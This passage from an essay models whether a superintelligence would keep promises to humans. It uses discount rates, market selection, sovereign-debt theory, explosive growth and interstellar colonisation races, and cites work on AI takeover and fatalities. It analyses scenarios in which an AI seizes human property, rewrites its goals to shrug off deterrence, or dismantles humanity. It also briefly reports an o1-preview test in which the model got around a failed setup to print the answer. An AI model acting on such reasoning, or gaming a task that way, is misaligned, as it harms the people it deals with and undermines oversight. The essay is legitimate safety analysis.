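After the revolution of 1688, the Crown could not change its agreements without the consent of Parliament, which represented people with wealth. Government borrowing rose more than tenfold in nine years, although England spent most of them at war with France. North and Weingast conclude that institutions are most useful when a ruler's discount rate jumps and reputation fails. Sussman and Yafeh's reply, also titled *Constitutions and Commitment*, finds that the risk premium on British government debt stayed high and even rose in the decades after 1688, and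 that interest rates kept moving with wars and political instability for much of the eighteenth century. This weakens the case that the new institutions reassured lenders, but it supports the link between war and doubts about repayment. Humans dealing with a superintelligence that nobody could constrain would have no equivalent of Parliament and would depend on reputation alone.

A promise must survive the most dangerous period in which the superintelligence could break it, but a short danger matters less than the yearly hazard suggests. Suppose a superintelligence discounts at 2% a year in peacetime and enters a five-year war that adds a hazard of 15% a year, which gives it a 47% chance of surviving the war. If it survives, the benefits of trust will continue as before. At the start of the war, trust is worth 24.7 years of benefits to it, so it still won't seize land worth 20 years of benefits.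 If the war hazard is 20% a year, its chance of surviving falls to 37% and trust is worth only 19.7 years of benefits, so it seizes the land.

War may also increase the gain from breaking a promise, since stolen resources can help to win it. Suppose the superintelligence values the rest of its future at 1,000 years' worth of the benefits of trust. If seizing the land raised its chance of survival by three percentage points, that alone would be worth 30 years of benefits. A more patient superintelligence would value its future more, so it would be more tempted to seize the land. Some kings who defaulted in order to pay their armies may have been protecting a long future, contrary to North and Weingast's explanation.

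### Why patient traders end up owning more

Danger makes a given agent hastier, whereas competition changes which agents hold the resources. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*, ask which traders a market favours in the long run. They prove that, under certain conditions, only traders' discount factors and the accuracy of their beliefs determine who survives. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, express this as a survival index,

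s = ln δ − I,

where I measures how far a trader's beliefs are from the truth and is zero if they are correct. A trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually consumes almost nothing. Willingness to take risks doesn't affect who survives.

Patient traders get ahead by saving more. In the simplest version of the model, a trader spends a share 1 − δ of its wealth each year and invests the rest. If two traders with correct beliefs start with equal consumption, one with a δ of 0.99 and the other with 0.95, the patient one consumes nearly eight times as much as the other after 50 years and about 62 times as much after 100.

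Patience can even make up for poor judgement. If the two traders bet each year on a fair coin, the patient one could believe that heads comes up 60% of the time and still drive out the other, who knows the true odds but has a δ of 0.95. *Evolution of Impatience* (Levine, Modica and colleagues, 2015) summarises Blume and Easley's work, which began with a 1992 paper, as showing that selection favours the patient over the smart.

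The proof assumes that traders live for ever, that they can insure against every possible event, and that total output stays within fixed limits. The result can fail when traders can't insure against everything. The model also assumes that nobody can steal, so an economy of AIs would have to provide secure property before selection could make its members patient.

Selection may also come too late to protect people. At the discount factors above, an impatient AI that started out consuming twenty times as much as a patient one, perhaps because it had robbed people, would take about 73 years to fall behind. Its victims would already have lost their property.

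Stefanski and Trew (2020), in *Selection, Patience, and the Interest Rate*, argue that a similar process has changed human societies. Real interest rates fell from about 12% in the fourteenth century to just over 1% today. In their model, patient families have more children and pass on their patience, so the population becomes more patient. When they set the spread of patience to match modern experiments, the model reproduces most of the fall. In German survey data, people who describe themselves as patient also tend to have more children. But the model assumes that children inherit patience exactly, and the survey can't show that patient families had more children in the Middle Ages. If the explanation is right, selection took centuries, but AIs that copied themselves could go through generations much faster.

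### What natural selection favours

An animal that delays having offspring for a year may die first, and its neighbours' descendants will have multiplied in the meantime. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012) quantify the second disadvantage in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*. If a population grows by a factor of λ each period, an offspring born now will have become λ individuals by the next period, so it is worth λ offspring born then.

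Robson and Samuelson (2008), in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty*, show that when each individual's risk of death is independent of everyone else's, selection favours a discount rate equal to population growth plus mortality. If a population grows by 2% a year and 3% of its members die, the favoured rate is 5%. Higher mortality doesn't raise the rate if the birth rate stays the same, because each extra point of mortality takes a point off population growth.

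This result is compatible with the market result because neither part of the rate is pure time preference. Mortality is a hazard, and population growth is the return on an early birth. Growth could still produce very hasty agents, since it would add 69% a year to the rate in a population of AIs that doubled every year.

For people, the rule predicts more patience than researchers observe. Robson and Samuelson cite annual mortality among hunter-gatherers of 1% at age ten and 4% at age sixty, and the human population hardly grew for most of its history. The rule therefore gives discount rates of 1% to 4% a year, but some estimates of people's time preference are between 12% and 20%.

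They suggest that shared risks explain part of the gap. Suppose that each year there is a 95% chance that 98% of a population survives and a 5% chance of a disaster that only 30% survive. Average survival is then 94.6%, equivalent to a continuous mortality rate of 5.6% a year. If the population is stable in the long run, selection favours a discount rate of 5.6% when each individual faces this risk separately and 7.9% when disasters strike everyone together. A disaster that hits every family equally doesn't change which family is ahead, so selection favours those that multiply fastest in the good years.

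The calculation assumes that a disaster affects all ages equally and never kills everybody. AIs that depended on the same power grid or software would share risks in this way. If the calculation applied to them, copies that spread quickly between failures would outnumber more cautious ones.

Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, reaches a rate of about 2% a year by a different route. A child carries only half of a parent's genes, so a benefit to the child counts half as much in natural selection as the same benefit to the parent. If the child receives the benefit one generation later, about 29 years, its value halves over that time, which is a discount rate of 2.4% a year. This reason for discounting doesn't apply to benefits that parents receive later in their own lives.

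Robson and colleagues object that the argument can't hold for parents of every age at once, since a 30-year-old mother would have 30 years to wait and therefore a lower discount rate. In their own model, sexual reproduction may make people more patient. The dispute matters little for AIs that copy themselves exactly because, as Rogers notes, the halving effect vanishes when offspring are genetically identical to their parents, which leaves only population growth in his formula.

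All these results depend on a population whose members differ in patience and pass it on. They don't apply to a single superintelligence with no competitors, however long it lives.

### The farmer and the sheriff

Levine and colleagues describe a situation in which selection favours impatience. Their game has two populations, farmers and sheriffs, who meet at random and each start with a bushel of wheat. A farmer can plant some of it and harvest more later. A sheriff can spend some of it preparing a punishment, then demand a payment from the farmer. If the farmer doesn't pay at harvest, the sheriff carries out the punishment a period later.

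A farmer who refuses to pay at harvest is punished one period later, and this delay protects impatient farmers. A farmer with a discount factor of δ will pay at most δ times the damage the punishment would do. If δ is 0.5, for example, a farmer facing a loss of 0.36 bushels will pay at most 0.18. A sheriff who knows this demands less, and also prepares a smaller punishment because threats bring in less.

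In the table's example, planting k bushels yields a harvest of √k, and a sheriff who spends k on punishment can destroy 1.2√k. Sheriffs are fully patient, and meeting one also gives the farmer a benefit worth 0.5 bushels, such as the use of better land.

| Bushels of wheat | Patient farmer (δ = 1) | Impatient farmer (δ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Planted | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Harvested | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Profit if no sheriff comes | 0.25 | 0.19 |
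| Damage the sheriff can do | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| Payment the sheriff demands | 0.72 | 0.18 |
| Profit after meeting a sheriff | 0.03 | 0.51 |

The impatient farmer plants too little and so earns less when nobody interferes. But a patient farmer loses far more to the sheriff. In this example, the impatient farmer does better when the chance of meeting a sheriff exceeds about 12%.

Levine and colleagues let both populations evolve, with more wheat meaning more descendants regardless of when the wheat arrives. Sheriffs become fully patient, because they must prepare punishments before they benefit from them, but farmers don't. With the numbers above, and farmers free to have any discount factor, the model settles with farmers at a δ of about 0.85 and sheriffs making up 6% of the population. Society would be better off with patient farmers, who grow more wheat, and impatient sheriffs, who waste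 none on punishment.

The result holds only if sheriffs can see how patient each farmer is. If they couldn't, they would demand the same from everyone, and a patient farmer would do at least as well as an impatient one. AIs that could read each other's code would see this more easily than people do.

Losing other people's trust is also a delayed punishment, so an AI that evolved to withstand extortion by its rivals would respond weakly to it. If each period lasted a year, an AI with a δ of 0.85 would keep a promise only if it gained less from breaking it than about six years' worth of the benefits of keeping it. Humans who can't punish a superintelligence wouldn't cause this impatience, but they could suffer from it.

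A superintelligence could also be the sheriff, with humans as the farmers, and patience would then make it demand more. In the example, a sheriff with a δ of 0.5 facing a patient farmer would ask for 0.36 bushels, and a fully patient sheriff would ask for twice that. The patient sheriff has a long-term interest in the farmer's wealth but no reason to leave the farmer much of it. The same is true of Thompson's patient AI, which taxes people instead of paying them.

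### Competition that rewrites an AI's goals

Farmers in this game can only become more or less patient, but an AI that can edit itself might find a better defence against threats. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) suggest in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that an AI could visibly change its goals so that it would hate giving in to blackmail. Rivals would then have no reason to threaten it, and it could stay patient in everything else.

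Deciding what counts as blackmail is difficult. Miller and colleagues point out that a barista also withholds coffee until the customer pays. An AI that treated "we will stop trading with you if you take our land" as blackmail would ignore it. Humans would then lose their only way to deter the AI from breaking a promise, even if it were perfectly patient.

Miller and colleagues dispute a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. They expect an AI's goals to depend on its competitors. An AI far stronger than everyone else can keep its original goals. An AI with a few powerful peers will change its goals somewhat so that the others treat it better. In a "hyper-competitive" environment, an AI will have to give up nearly all of its original goals.

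They define that environment by four conditions: many AIs compete for resources they need to survive, any AI slightly weaker than its neighbours dies, all the AIs have the same technology, and they have no agreement to limit the competition. Suppose each AI devotes a share p of its goals to winning favourable treatment from other AIs, and the rest to what it originally wanted, such as paperclips. An AI with a slightly higher p gets slightly more resources, and those that fall behind die. So p rises almost to 1 among the survivors, and they all end up with goals suited to survival.

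An AI at the edge of survival would act as if its discount rate were very high, even if it wanted to survive indefinitely and so cared about the distant future. If keeping a promise to humans used 2% of its resources this year and its neighbours made no such sacrifice, it might not survive long enough to benefit from being trusted. It would still have strong reasons to be reliable towards AIs whose help it needed, but humans would benefit only if they had something comparable to offer.

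The ability to rewrite goals also makes reputation less valuable. An AI that had broken its word could visibly change itself into one that hated breaking promises, and others could then trust it again. Miller and colleagues conclude that it would lose less by cheating, which means L would shrink, as it does when victims forgive quickly. But the same ability could pressure AIs to be honest, because others might wonder why an AI that could prove its honesty hadn't done so.

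More hopefully, they suggest that an AI that became the strongest in the solar system might expect to meet equals elsewhere in the universe, and might treat life on Earth well to give them evidence of its goals. As with Assadi's bystanders, this reason to behave well would disappear if those equals could inspect its code.

### Which conditions favour patience

Secure property, shared risk and conflict would affect humans differently depending on how many AIs there were. A single superintelligence without rivals would face little danger from others, and nothing would select for or against its patience, so humans would have to hope that training had given it patient goals.

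When there are many AIs, secure property favours patience more than any other condition, because it lowers every AI's hazard rate and the patient ones gradually come to own more. But something has to make the property secure. If AIs protected human property as well as their own, humans would depend much less on any one AI's patience. If they protected only each other's, patient AIs would have good reason to keep promises among themselves, but promises to humans would hold only if breaking them damaged trust between AIs.

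Shared risk and open conflict mostly favour haste. Disasters that strike every AI at once reward the AIs that expand quickly between disasters, and a war can lead an honest AI to steal. Conflict does favour patience in AIs that make threats, but they would use that patience to extract more from everyone else.

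## Does rapid growth make promises easier or harder to keep?

An AI-run economy might grow so fast that a superintelligence with no enemies and no time preference would still act impatiently. It could invest anything it took from humans now, so its rate of return, r, would work as a discount rate.

The long life that Thompson expects to make a digital mind patient doesn't change this. An immortal AI whose capital doubled every year would value an income of $1 a year forever at only about $1.40 today, so it would break a promise whenever the gain was worth more than about seventeen months of the income it got from being trusted.

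### How fast could its capital grow?

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated how fast a fully automated economy could grow, using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce, partly because extra factories would have no workers. If robots did all the work, the economy could build more robots and reinvest far more of its output. Binder found that output could then double roughly every year, even with 2017 production methods. Allowing for construction delays, doubling would still take well under two years, or closer to two without fossil fuels. The estimate leaves out new technology, which would speed growth up, and the rising cost of raw materials, which would slow it down.

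In *When will AI transform the physical world*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss a case for much faster growth, with output doubling every week, and the limits natural resources would set on it.

Doubling once a year is a continuous growth rate of 69%, because e^0.69 is about 2. The table shows the largest gain from breaking a promise that the loss of trust could outweigh at different growth rates, if neither the gain nor the benefits of trust grow.

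| Time for the AI's capital to double | Yearly return (r) | Largest gain that lost trust can deter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | about 3,600% | 10 days of benefits |
| 1 year | 69% | 17 months of benefits |
| 2 years | 35% | 2.9 years of benefits |
| 20 years | 3.5% | 29 years of benefits |
| 700 years | 0.1% | 1,000 years of benefits |

Returns could be even higher at the start of the expansion. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour, a return of more than 800% a year. That return would fall as robots became common and their work became cheap. The economy would grow more slowly at first, because it has few robots today. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double, then another two to double again.

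### Is it better to wait a moment longer?

The table assumes that the property a superintelligence could take stays the same size. To allow for growth, suppose it will rob humans sooner or later and only has to choose between now and a moment later. Let g be the yearly growth rate of what it could seize. If it takes G now and invests it for a short time dt, it ends up with G(1 + r dt). If it waits, it enjoys the benefits of trust for that time, L dt, and then takes G(1 + g dt). Waiting pays if

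L dt + G(1 + g dt) ≥ G(1 + r dt).

Subtracting G from both sides and dividing by G dt leaves

L/G ≥ r − g.

If g is zero, this is the same as the earlier condition for k, with r in its place.

Suppose that losing people's trust would cost a superintelligence 5% of the value of their land each year, and that the land doesn't grow. While the AI's capital doubles every year, r − g is 69% with continuous compounding, so it does better to take the land at once. After growth slows to 0.1% a year, the 5% loss is far more than enough to make leaving the land alone worthwhile. The temptation to break promises is therefore strongest during the first industrial expansion.

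That expansion can't last forever. The Sun gives off roughly 20 trillion times as much energy as humanity uses, which is about 44 doublings. An economy that doubled its energy use every year and stayed in the solar system would need more than the Sun's entire output in less than half a century.

The condition only compares robbing humans now with robbing them a moment later. A superintelligence that would rather steal today than next month might still do best by never stealing, if the boom is almost over. In the next table, the land is worth 100 and trust brings 5 a year forever. The AI's capital doubles yearly until the boom ends and then grows at 0.1%.

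| Years of boom still to come | Value today of keeping the promise | The same, with a 1% yearly chance that trust stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 455 |
| 2 | 1,255 | 117 |
| 4 | 319 | 34 |
| 6 | 85 | 14 |
| 10 | 12 | 8 |

In the middle column, keeping the promise is worth more than the land once the boom has less than about six years left. In a 44-year boom, the land would be at risk for the first 38 years. A 1% yearly hazard shortens the safe period to the last two years or so, because it removes most of the value of trust in the centuries of slow growth after the boom.

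### Why governments repay their debts

Economists made a similar comparison when they asked why governments repay foreign loans that no court can enforce. The usual answer, as with kings who borrowed from their subjects, was that a defaulter would find it hard to borrow again. Bulow and Rogoff (1988), in *Sovereign Debt*, proved that this threat can't be enough if the government can still save abroad after defaulting. At some point its debt will be about as large, relative to its future income, as it will ever get. It can then stop paying and put the money it would have repaid into foreign assets. Those assets will protect it against bad years at least as well as new loans would have, so it no longer needs a reputation for repaying.

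Their proof assumes that the interest rate is high enough relative to growth that the country's future income has a finite total value today. Hellwig and Lorenzoni (2006), in *Bubbles and Self-Enforcing Debt*, showed that debt can survive without that assumption. Leaving uncertainty aside, borrowers who risk only their future credit will repay if their credit limits grow at least as fast as the interest rate. Suppose a government has borrowed up to its limit of 100 at 5% interest. If the limit rises by 5% a year, it can pay all the interest with new borrowing, without using its own income. If the limit rises by only 2%, it must pay 3 from its own income in the first year, and it does better to default.

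This is the condition L/G ≥ r − g with L equal to zero. Bulow and Rogoff accept that a default might also harm a country in other ways, such as by starting a trade war, but then the country can borrow only as much as that harm would justify. Likewise, if a superintelligence can invest whatever it seizes, human property is protected only up to the value of the other benefits the superintelligence would lose by seizing it. Bloise, Polemarchakis and Vailakis, in *Sustainable debt*, found that reputation can support debt if the interest rate repeatedly falls below the growth rate, even if it does not stay there, provided that borrowers have only limited ways to insure themselves.

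### Waiting because there will be more to take

When something is growing in value, a superintelligence may leave it alone simply because it will be worth more later. Suppose the AI has promised not to cut down a forest. The timber gains 8% in value each year, while its other investments earn 5%. It would leave the trees standing even if it didn't care about anyone's trust. Growth slows as trees age, and once it fell below 5% the AI would cut them down. If trust were worth 1% of the timber's value each year, it would wait until growth fell below 4%. Until growth fell below 5%, people watching the forest would see the promise kept in either case.

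Human savings could be in the same position as the forest. Suppose people own shares in the AI-run economy, earn the same return r as the superintelligence, and spend a fraction c of their wealth each year. Their wealth then grows at r − c, so r − g is equal to c and the condition becomes

L/G ≥ c.

If people hold their wealth in shares and spend 2% of it a year, trust needs to be worth only 2% of that wealth to the superintelligence each year, however fast the economy is growing. Trust would need to be worth 69% of their land's value each year for the superintelligence to leave the land alone. Rapid growth is therefore much more dangerous for land than for shares, unless a shortage of sites makes land values rise quickly.

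Spending more makes shareholders a more tempting target. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting half of its output would double every 20 months, growing 42% a year. If investments could still earn 69%, returns would exceed growth by 27 percentage points.

This protection lasts only while trust is worth more to the superintelligence each year than the amount people spend from their savings. It loses little by letting the savings grow, because it can take them later. If trust is worth 5% of the savings each year and people spend 2%, it waits. If the value of trust later falls to 1%, it takes everything, and after ten doublings the savings would be about a thousand times their original size. A rival that might take them first would make it act sooner.

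### When trust becomes more valuable too

In the calculations so far, the benefits of trust stay at 5 a year while the economy doubles every year. If the benefits also doubled every year, their growth would exactly offset the discounting, and each year's benefits would be worth 5 today. A grab worth 100 would then be a mistake for any superintelligence that expected the boom to last more than 20 years. Over a 44-year boom, the benefits of trust would be worth 220.

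Whether the rewards of keeping promises grow with the economy depends on whose trust the superintelligence earns. Human workers can produce only so much more, so their trust becomes less important as machines multiply. The trust of other AIs could become more valuable as the economy they run grows.

Assadi, whose argument rests on trust among AIs, thinks speed matters for another reason. If AIs become capable gradually, they will join an economy that already runs on human property law and would lose a lot by replacing that law. If one AI leaps ahead within days, it won't have become part of that economy. He puts the chance of a software explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself without new chips or outside data, at only 5–10%. Binder's yearly doubling doesn't require such an explosion, so the economy could grow extremely fast while many AIs still depended on each other's property rights.

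A single superintelligence without rivals might also gain less from speed than r suggests. Suppose it seizes property that adds 1% to its capital. If its capital doubles every year, it reaches the limit set by sunlight about five days sooner than otherwise. If it values every year equally, it gains only about five days of output at the final level. If the trust it lost were worth a millionth of that output each year, the loss would outweigh the gain after about 14,000 years. But it is hard to say whose trust would be worth that much to an AI with no equals. If rivals were competing for the same sunlight, an extra 1% at the start could mean a permanently larger share.

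### Does Earth's small share protect it?

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, an essay on his research institute's website, Yudkowsky argues that a large fortune doesn't make its owner spend even a little on a goal the owner doesn't share. He is answering optimists who conclude that superintelligences will have no use for Earth's sunlight because it is only about 5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's output. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up only that fraction of the Sun's energy by leaving a gap for Earth. In proportion, asking for that gap is like asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion.

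Yudkowsky also doubts that humans could buy the sunlight. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but this assumes that both populations go on existing, and he points out that horses did not always earn enough to pay for their hay. Trade would save Earth only if humans could turn its sunlight into something the superintelligence valued more than what it could make from the same light.

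The optimists' argument, as usually stated, fails because the size of the gain matters only relative to the loss. Suppose the AI values each unit of resources equally. Earth's share of sunlight would be a steady gain, like the stolen farm's harvests, so the discount rate cancels out. The AI would then benefit from taking that share unless the lost trust reduced its income by more than 5 parts in 10 billion. The answer would be the same if its income, Earth's share and the value of trust were all a million times smaller.

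*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) reaches a similar result in a model of bargaining between humans and AI. When the AI cares only about its own output, whether trade can leave humans as well off as before AI depends on how much the AI needs what humans supply, not on how capable it is. If it needs nothing from them, humans stay as well off only if the share of resources they need for that is smaller than the share of output the AI would lose in a conflict.

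Growth shrinks both of those shares. Better technology lets humans live just as well on fewer resources, but any fixed damage they could do becomes a smaller fraction of the AI's output. If resources became 100 times as productive for humans while the AI's output rose 1,000-fold, humans' protection, measured as the damage share divided by the resource share, would fall by 90%.

Earth's small share of sunlight helps humans if the AI's loss from robbing them is a fraction of its whole income. If other AIs responded by cutting their dealings with it by one part in a billion, the sunlight would not be worth taking. The Arnault analogy leaves this out, because Arnault breaks no promise when he refuses to give a stranger $77, and nobody trusts him less. If he stole $77 from a stranger, he could lose far more than he gained. A reader commenting on a forum copy of *The Sun is big* makes a related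 objection, that humans would be asking to keep something they already have. The AI gives up the same amount of sunlight whether it gives humans something new or lets them keep what they have, but only taking what they have would break a promise. Yudkowsky's conclusion then depends on his claim with Soares that a superintelligence would lose almost nothing by cheating humans.

Another commenter noted that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, roughly 0.1% of his fortune. That is more than a million times $77, but he chose the causes.

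### What if the AI has all it wants?

At a given level of wealth, diminishing returns shrink the gain from breaking a promise and the loss of trust by the same factor. If its returns diminish, an AI with the whole Sun at its disposal would hardly notice 5 parts in 10 billion, as the optimists might argue, but it would hardly notice losing trust worth a similar amount either. In Forethought's main example, the AI's utility from a wealth of w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w). With $2,000, it could gain only about two parts in a billion more utility by owning the universe. Patience hardly matters to such an AI, because neither land nor trust can make it noticeably better off, and even a faint dislike of breaking its word could decide whether it keeps its promise.

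Yudkowsky expects companies to select against AIs that are satisfied so easily. Training on hard problems rewards persistence, and he cites a test in which OpenAI's o1-preview was supposed to break into a program that had failed to start. The model found a way to start the program and had it print the answer.

A faint concern for humans may also be enough to make an AI that always wants more spare them. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that keeping humans alive would probably slow the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month. The AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. The notes put the chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to spare humans at about 85%, and the chance that such a motive wouldn't be enough at about 20%. These are guesses, but they show where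 the notes disagree with Yudkowsky.

Mohseni's model seems to point the other way. If the AI's goals are insatiable, the weight it must place on human welfare approaches 100% as its capability grows. Part of the difference comes from what "caring a little" means. Suppose an AI values humanity's survival as much as 1,000 paperclips. It will take Earth's sunlight as soon as it can use that light to make 1,001. If it is instead willing to give up a millionth of its income for humans, that is about 2,000 times what it would lose by sparing Earth's sunlight. As the AI grows, the first kind of concern is eventually outweighed, while the second leads it to give humans more. Nobody yet knows which kind of concern, if either, training would produce.

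Redwood Research also warns that an impatient AI, or one racing its rivals, might not spare humans even if it cared slightly about them. In its example, a month's delay becomes a problem if the AI would lose much more than one part in a million by waiting. An AI with a pure time preference of only 0.0012% a year would lose one part in a million from a month's delay, and an AI with a rate of 0.1% a year would lose about 80 parts in a million.

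Sparing people's lives also takes far fewer resources than keeping promises about their property. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so by Yudkowsky's figures 8 billion people need 800 gigawatts, about one part in 200,000 of Earth's sunlight. Redwood Research notes that an AI with only a slight concern for humans might boil the oceans while keeping people alive in a shelter. Those people would lose almost everything they owned.

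Leaving humans in control of their resources might also be risky for a superintelligence. In *But why would the AI kill us*, Soares argues that people who had built one superintelligence could build another, and that dismantling humanity might be easier than guarding against that. This risk doesn't depend on how much sunlight Earth receives.

Also, Earth's share would be tiny only at the end of the expansion. At the beginning, nearly all the mines, power stations and machine tools a superintelligence could use would be on Earth, and people would own many of them. Binder expects investors to start outbidding everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Human property would be a large part of what the AI could reach when its returns on investment were highest.

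## Would a race to settle space force haste?

The industrial boom around the Sun must end within decades, and slower growth afterwards would make promises easier to keep. But other stars would still be unclaimed. If several AIs could reach them, each might have to hurry while any remained, and might see human property at home as fuel for the journey.

### How the fastest settlers take over the frontier

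The economist Robin Hanson modelled such a race in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) to help explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations. In the model, whoever lands first at a star owns it. Some colonists would stay to build lasting cities, while others care only about moving on, and colonists pass these preferences on to their descendants. After enough generations, the frontier holds only descendants of those who moved on fastest, because everyone else has dropped behind. Patient traders can slowly take over a market where property is secure, but in this race nobody can enforce a claim to a star until someone lands there.

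A colony starts when a probe lands at a star. It builds mines and factories from local material, and eventually it launches probes of its own. Let R(s) be the number of probes it can afford after s years, once it has paid for a launcher. Let A(x) be the number that must set out for one, on average, to survive a journey of x light-years. If probes travel at speed v, a new generation starts every s + x/v years, and the frontier advances by x in that time. Its average speed is

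w = x/(s + x/v).

The winning strategy has the highest w for which R(s) is at least A(x), so that each colony leaves at least one successor. Under that strategy each colony leaves exactly one, because if colonies at the frontier could leave two each, some could launch a little sooner, still leave one, and pull ahead.

In the table's invented example, probes fly at half the speed of light, and half of those remaining fail every 5 light-years. The colony spends its first years setting up, then doubles about once a year until it slows as it uses up the best material.

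| Years at the star | Probes the colony can build | Distance at which one survives (light-years) | Years in flight | Average speed of the frontier (fraction of light speed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32 | 25 | 50 | 0.357 |
| 30 | 33,000 | 75 | 150 | 0.417 |
| 40 | 4.2 million | 110 | 220 | 0.423 |
| 60 | 1.1 billion | 150 | 300 | 0.417 |
| 100 | 69 billion | 180 | 360 | 0.391 |

The colony's frontier advances fastest if it leaves after about 40 years. Each doubling adds 5 light-years to the reach of its probes, so the best length of stay is the one that gives the most doublings per year. A colony that left after 20 years would have spent most of its stay setting up, and one that left after 100 would have spent decades growing slowly.

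Hanson proves that if probes face the same danger in every light-year, colonies at the frontier launch only after their local growth has begun to slow. In the Solar System, settlers who wanted their descendants to win the race would therefore not leave in earnest until economic growth, which has sped up over history, started to slow. They would also have good reason to improve their probes first, because a million probes that are twice as good at surviving the trip are worth at least as much as a trillion ordinary ones.

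### What the settlers are impatient about

A probe launched a year later is worth less to its makers because the frontier has moved further out by the time it arrives. The colony keeps investing as long as its capital grows faster than the value of a launched probe falls. Once the two rates are equal, it turns nearly everything into probes, so the local discount rate at departure equals the local growth rate. In the example, the colony grows by about 0.55 doublings a year at year 40, so its discount rate is 38% a year. A colony that impatient would break a promise to its neighbours for any gain worth more than about 2.6 years of the benefits of keeping it.

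Colonists hurry only to avoid falling behind, not out of pure time preference. Hanson finds that they have "infinite patience" about investments whose returns keep pace with the wave of settlement. In the example, a benefit that arrives at the same star a year later loses 32% of its value, but one that arrives a year later and 0.42 light-years further out loses nothing. Colonists would willingly fund research that took a thousand years if the results then helped whoever was at the frontier.

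Colonists who fall behind become somewhat less hasty. Each generation stays longer at its star and leaves at a lower growth rate, so its discount rate is lower too. But they will not stay once growth falls below a certain rate, and any who remain after the main launch want to leave as soon as possible if the launch has slowed local growth. They have no use for projects that pay off slowly, however large. Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the thick trunks standing. Despite its title, the paper never estimates what share of the universe's resources the race would burn, and it predicts that vast amounts would be left unused.

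### A promise kept in the Solar System

The race affects a promise to humans differently before and after the first launches. Before them, it gives a superintelligence a reason to grow as fast as it can, but not to launch early. Human land is in danger because the return on investment is already very high during the boom. The race adds a reason to want the proceeds, which matters most to an AI that might otherwise have been satisfied with less.

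After the launches, the Solar System contributes little to the frontier. Hanson's later essay *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* argues that the further anyone falls behind, the harder it becomes to influence events at the frontier, since neither help nor threats can travel faster than light. So a superintelligence that stayed home would be free of the race unless it tried to catch up. Hanson thinks some colonists would stay behind as the frontier moved on. Selection works only weakly against settlers who leave a few companions at each star, and those companions would eventually fill the regions the wave had passed. Their habits could be almost anything, because the race would have put little selection pressure on them.

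So it matters a great deal to humans whether the superintelligence on Earth has chosen to stay or is still trying to leave. One that is still trying to leave would strip whatever could speed up the next launch. It is unclear whether Earth would be a quick source of material or a slow one, because its ores and machines could support fast growth, but the matter deep in its interior would take a long time to dig out.

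Promises about other stars are even weaker, because humans can respond to a breach only by withholding something, and a colony 100 light-years away needs nothing from them. If a superintelligence promised humans a tenth of the stars it settled, its colonies would need their own reasons to keep the promise.

### What a delay costs

Even a superintelligence with no rivals has some reason to hurry, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are moving out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that something leaving Earth today at the speed of light could eventually reach any galaxy now within 16.5 billion light-years, about 20 billion galaxies in all. That radius shrinks by about one light-year every year, so a year's delay puts about three galaxies permanently out of reach.

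The table compares this with what a superintelligence might give up for humans. The five days come from the earlier example of an AI that doubles its capital every year and forgoes property worth 1% of it. The month is Redwood Research's upper guess at the delay from keeping humans alive.

| What the superintelligence gives up | Share of everything it could reach |
|---|---|
| The whole Solar System, for ever | at most 1 part in 10²¹ |
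| 5 days | 1 part in 365 billion |
| 1 month | 1 part in 60 billion (a quarter of a galaxy) |
| 1 year | 1 part in 5 billion (3 galaxies) |
| 1 million years | 0.02% |
| 1 billion years | 20% |

A superintelligence that left the Sun and all its planets alone would give up one star out of at least 10²¹, a smaller loss than a millisecond's delay in launching would cause. It would lose more by not using human resources at the start, when they could bring the launch forward. Humans might therefore have much better prospects if it could leave quickly without touching their property than if it needed that property to build its first probes.

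One part in 5 billion is a discount rate of 0.00000002% a year. Ord (2020) therefore rejects "a grand strategy of haste" in *The precipice*. A year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the speed of the probes, or the chance of launching them successfully, by more than one part in 5 billion. The reachable volume grows with the cube of the speed, so flying 1% faster brings 3% more galaxies within reach. A lone superintelligence could spend up to about 150 million years on the research needed for that 1% and still reach more galaxies than if it had launched immediately.

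The loss looks larger in absolute terms, because a quarter of a galaxy contains at least ten billion stars. An AI that wanted as many stars as possible would not give them up for nothing. Human cooperation would have to be worth one part in 60 billion of the AI's whole future to justify a month's delay. It might be worth that much if it made a disaster during the launch slightly less likely, but not if the superintelligence could manage the launch perfectly well alone.

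These losses matter only to an extremely patient AI. With a pure time preference of 0.1% a year, a benefit due in a million years has a weight of about 10⁻⁴³⁴, and reaching most other galaxies would take longer than that. So an AI that was only fairly patient would ignore them, and delay would matter to it only because of nearby stars. Ord also assumes that the expansion of the universe will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. If it did not, these limits might not hold, and a lone settler could lose much less by waiting.

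Rivals give an AI another reason to hurry, because it loses a star if someone else reaches it first, just as it does if the star recedes out of reach. At half the speed of light, a star 100,000 light-years away takes 200,000 years to reach, so an AI that left a year after its rival could still win by flying just 0.0005% faster. For a star 4 light-years away, it would have to fly about 14% faster. The AI with better engineering would therefore get all but the nearest stars, even if it started late. This weakens the case for seizing human property to leave sooner.

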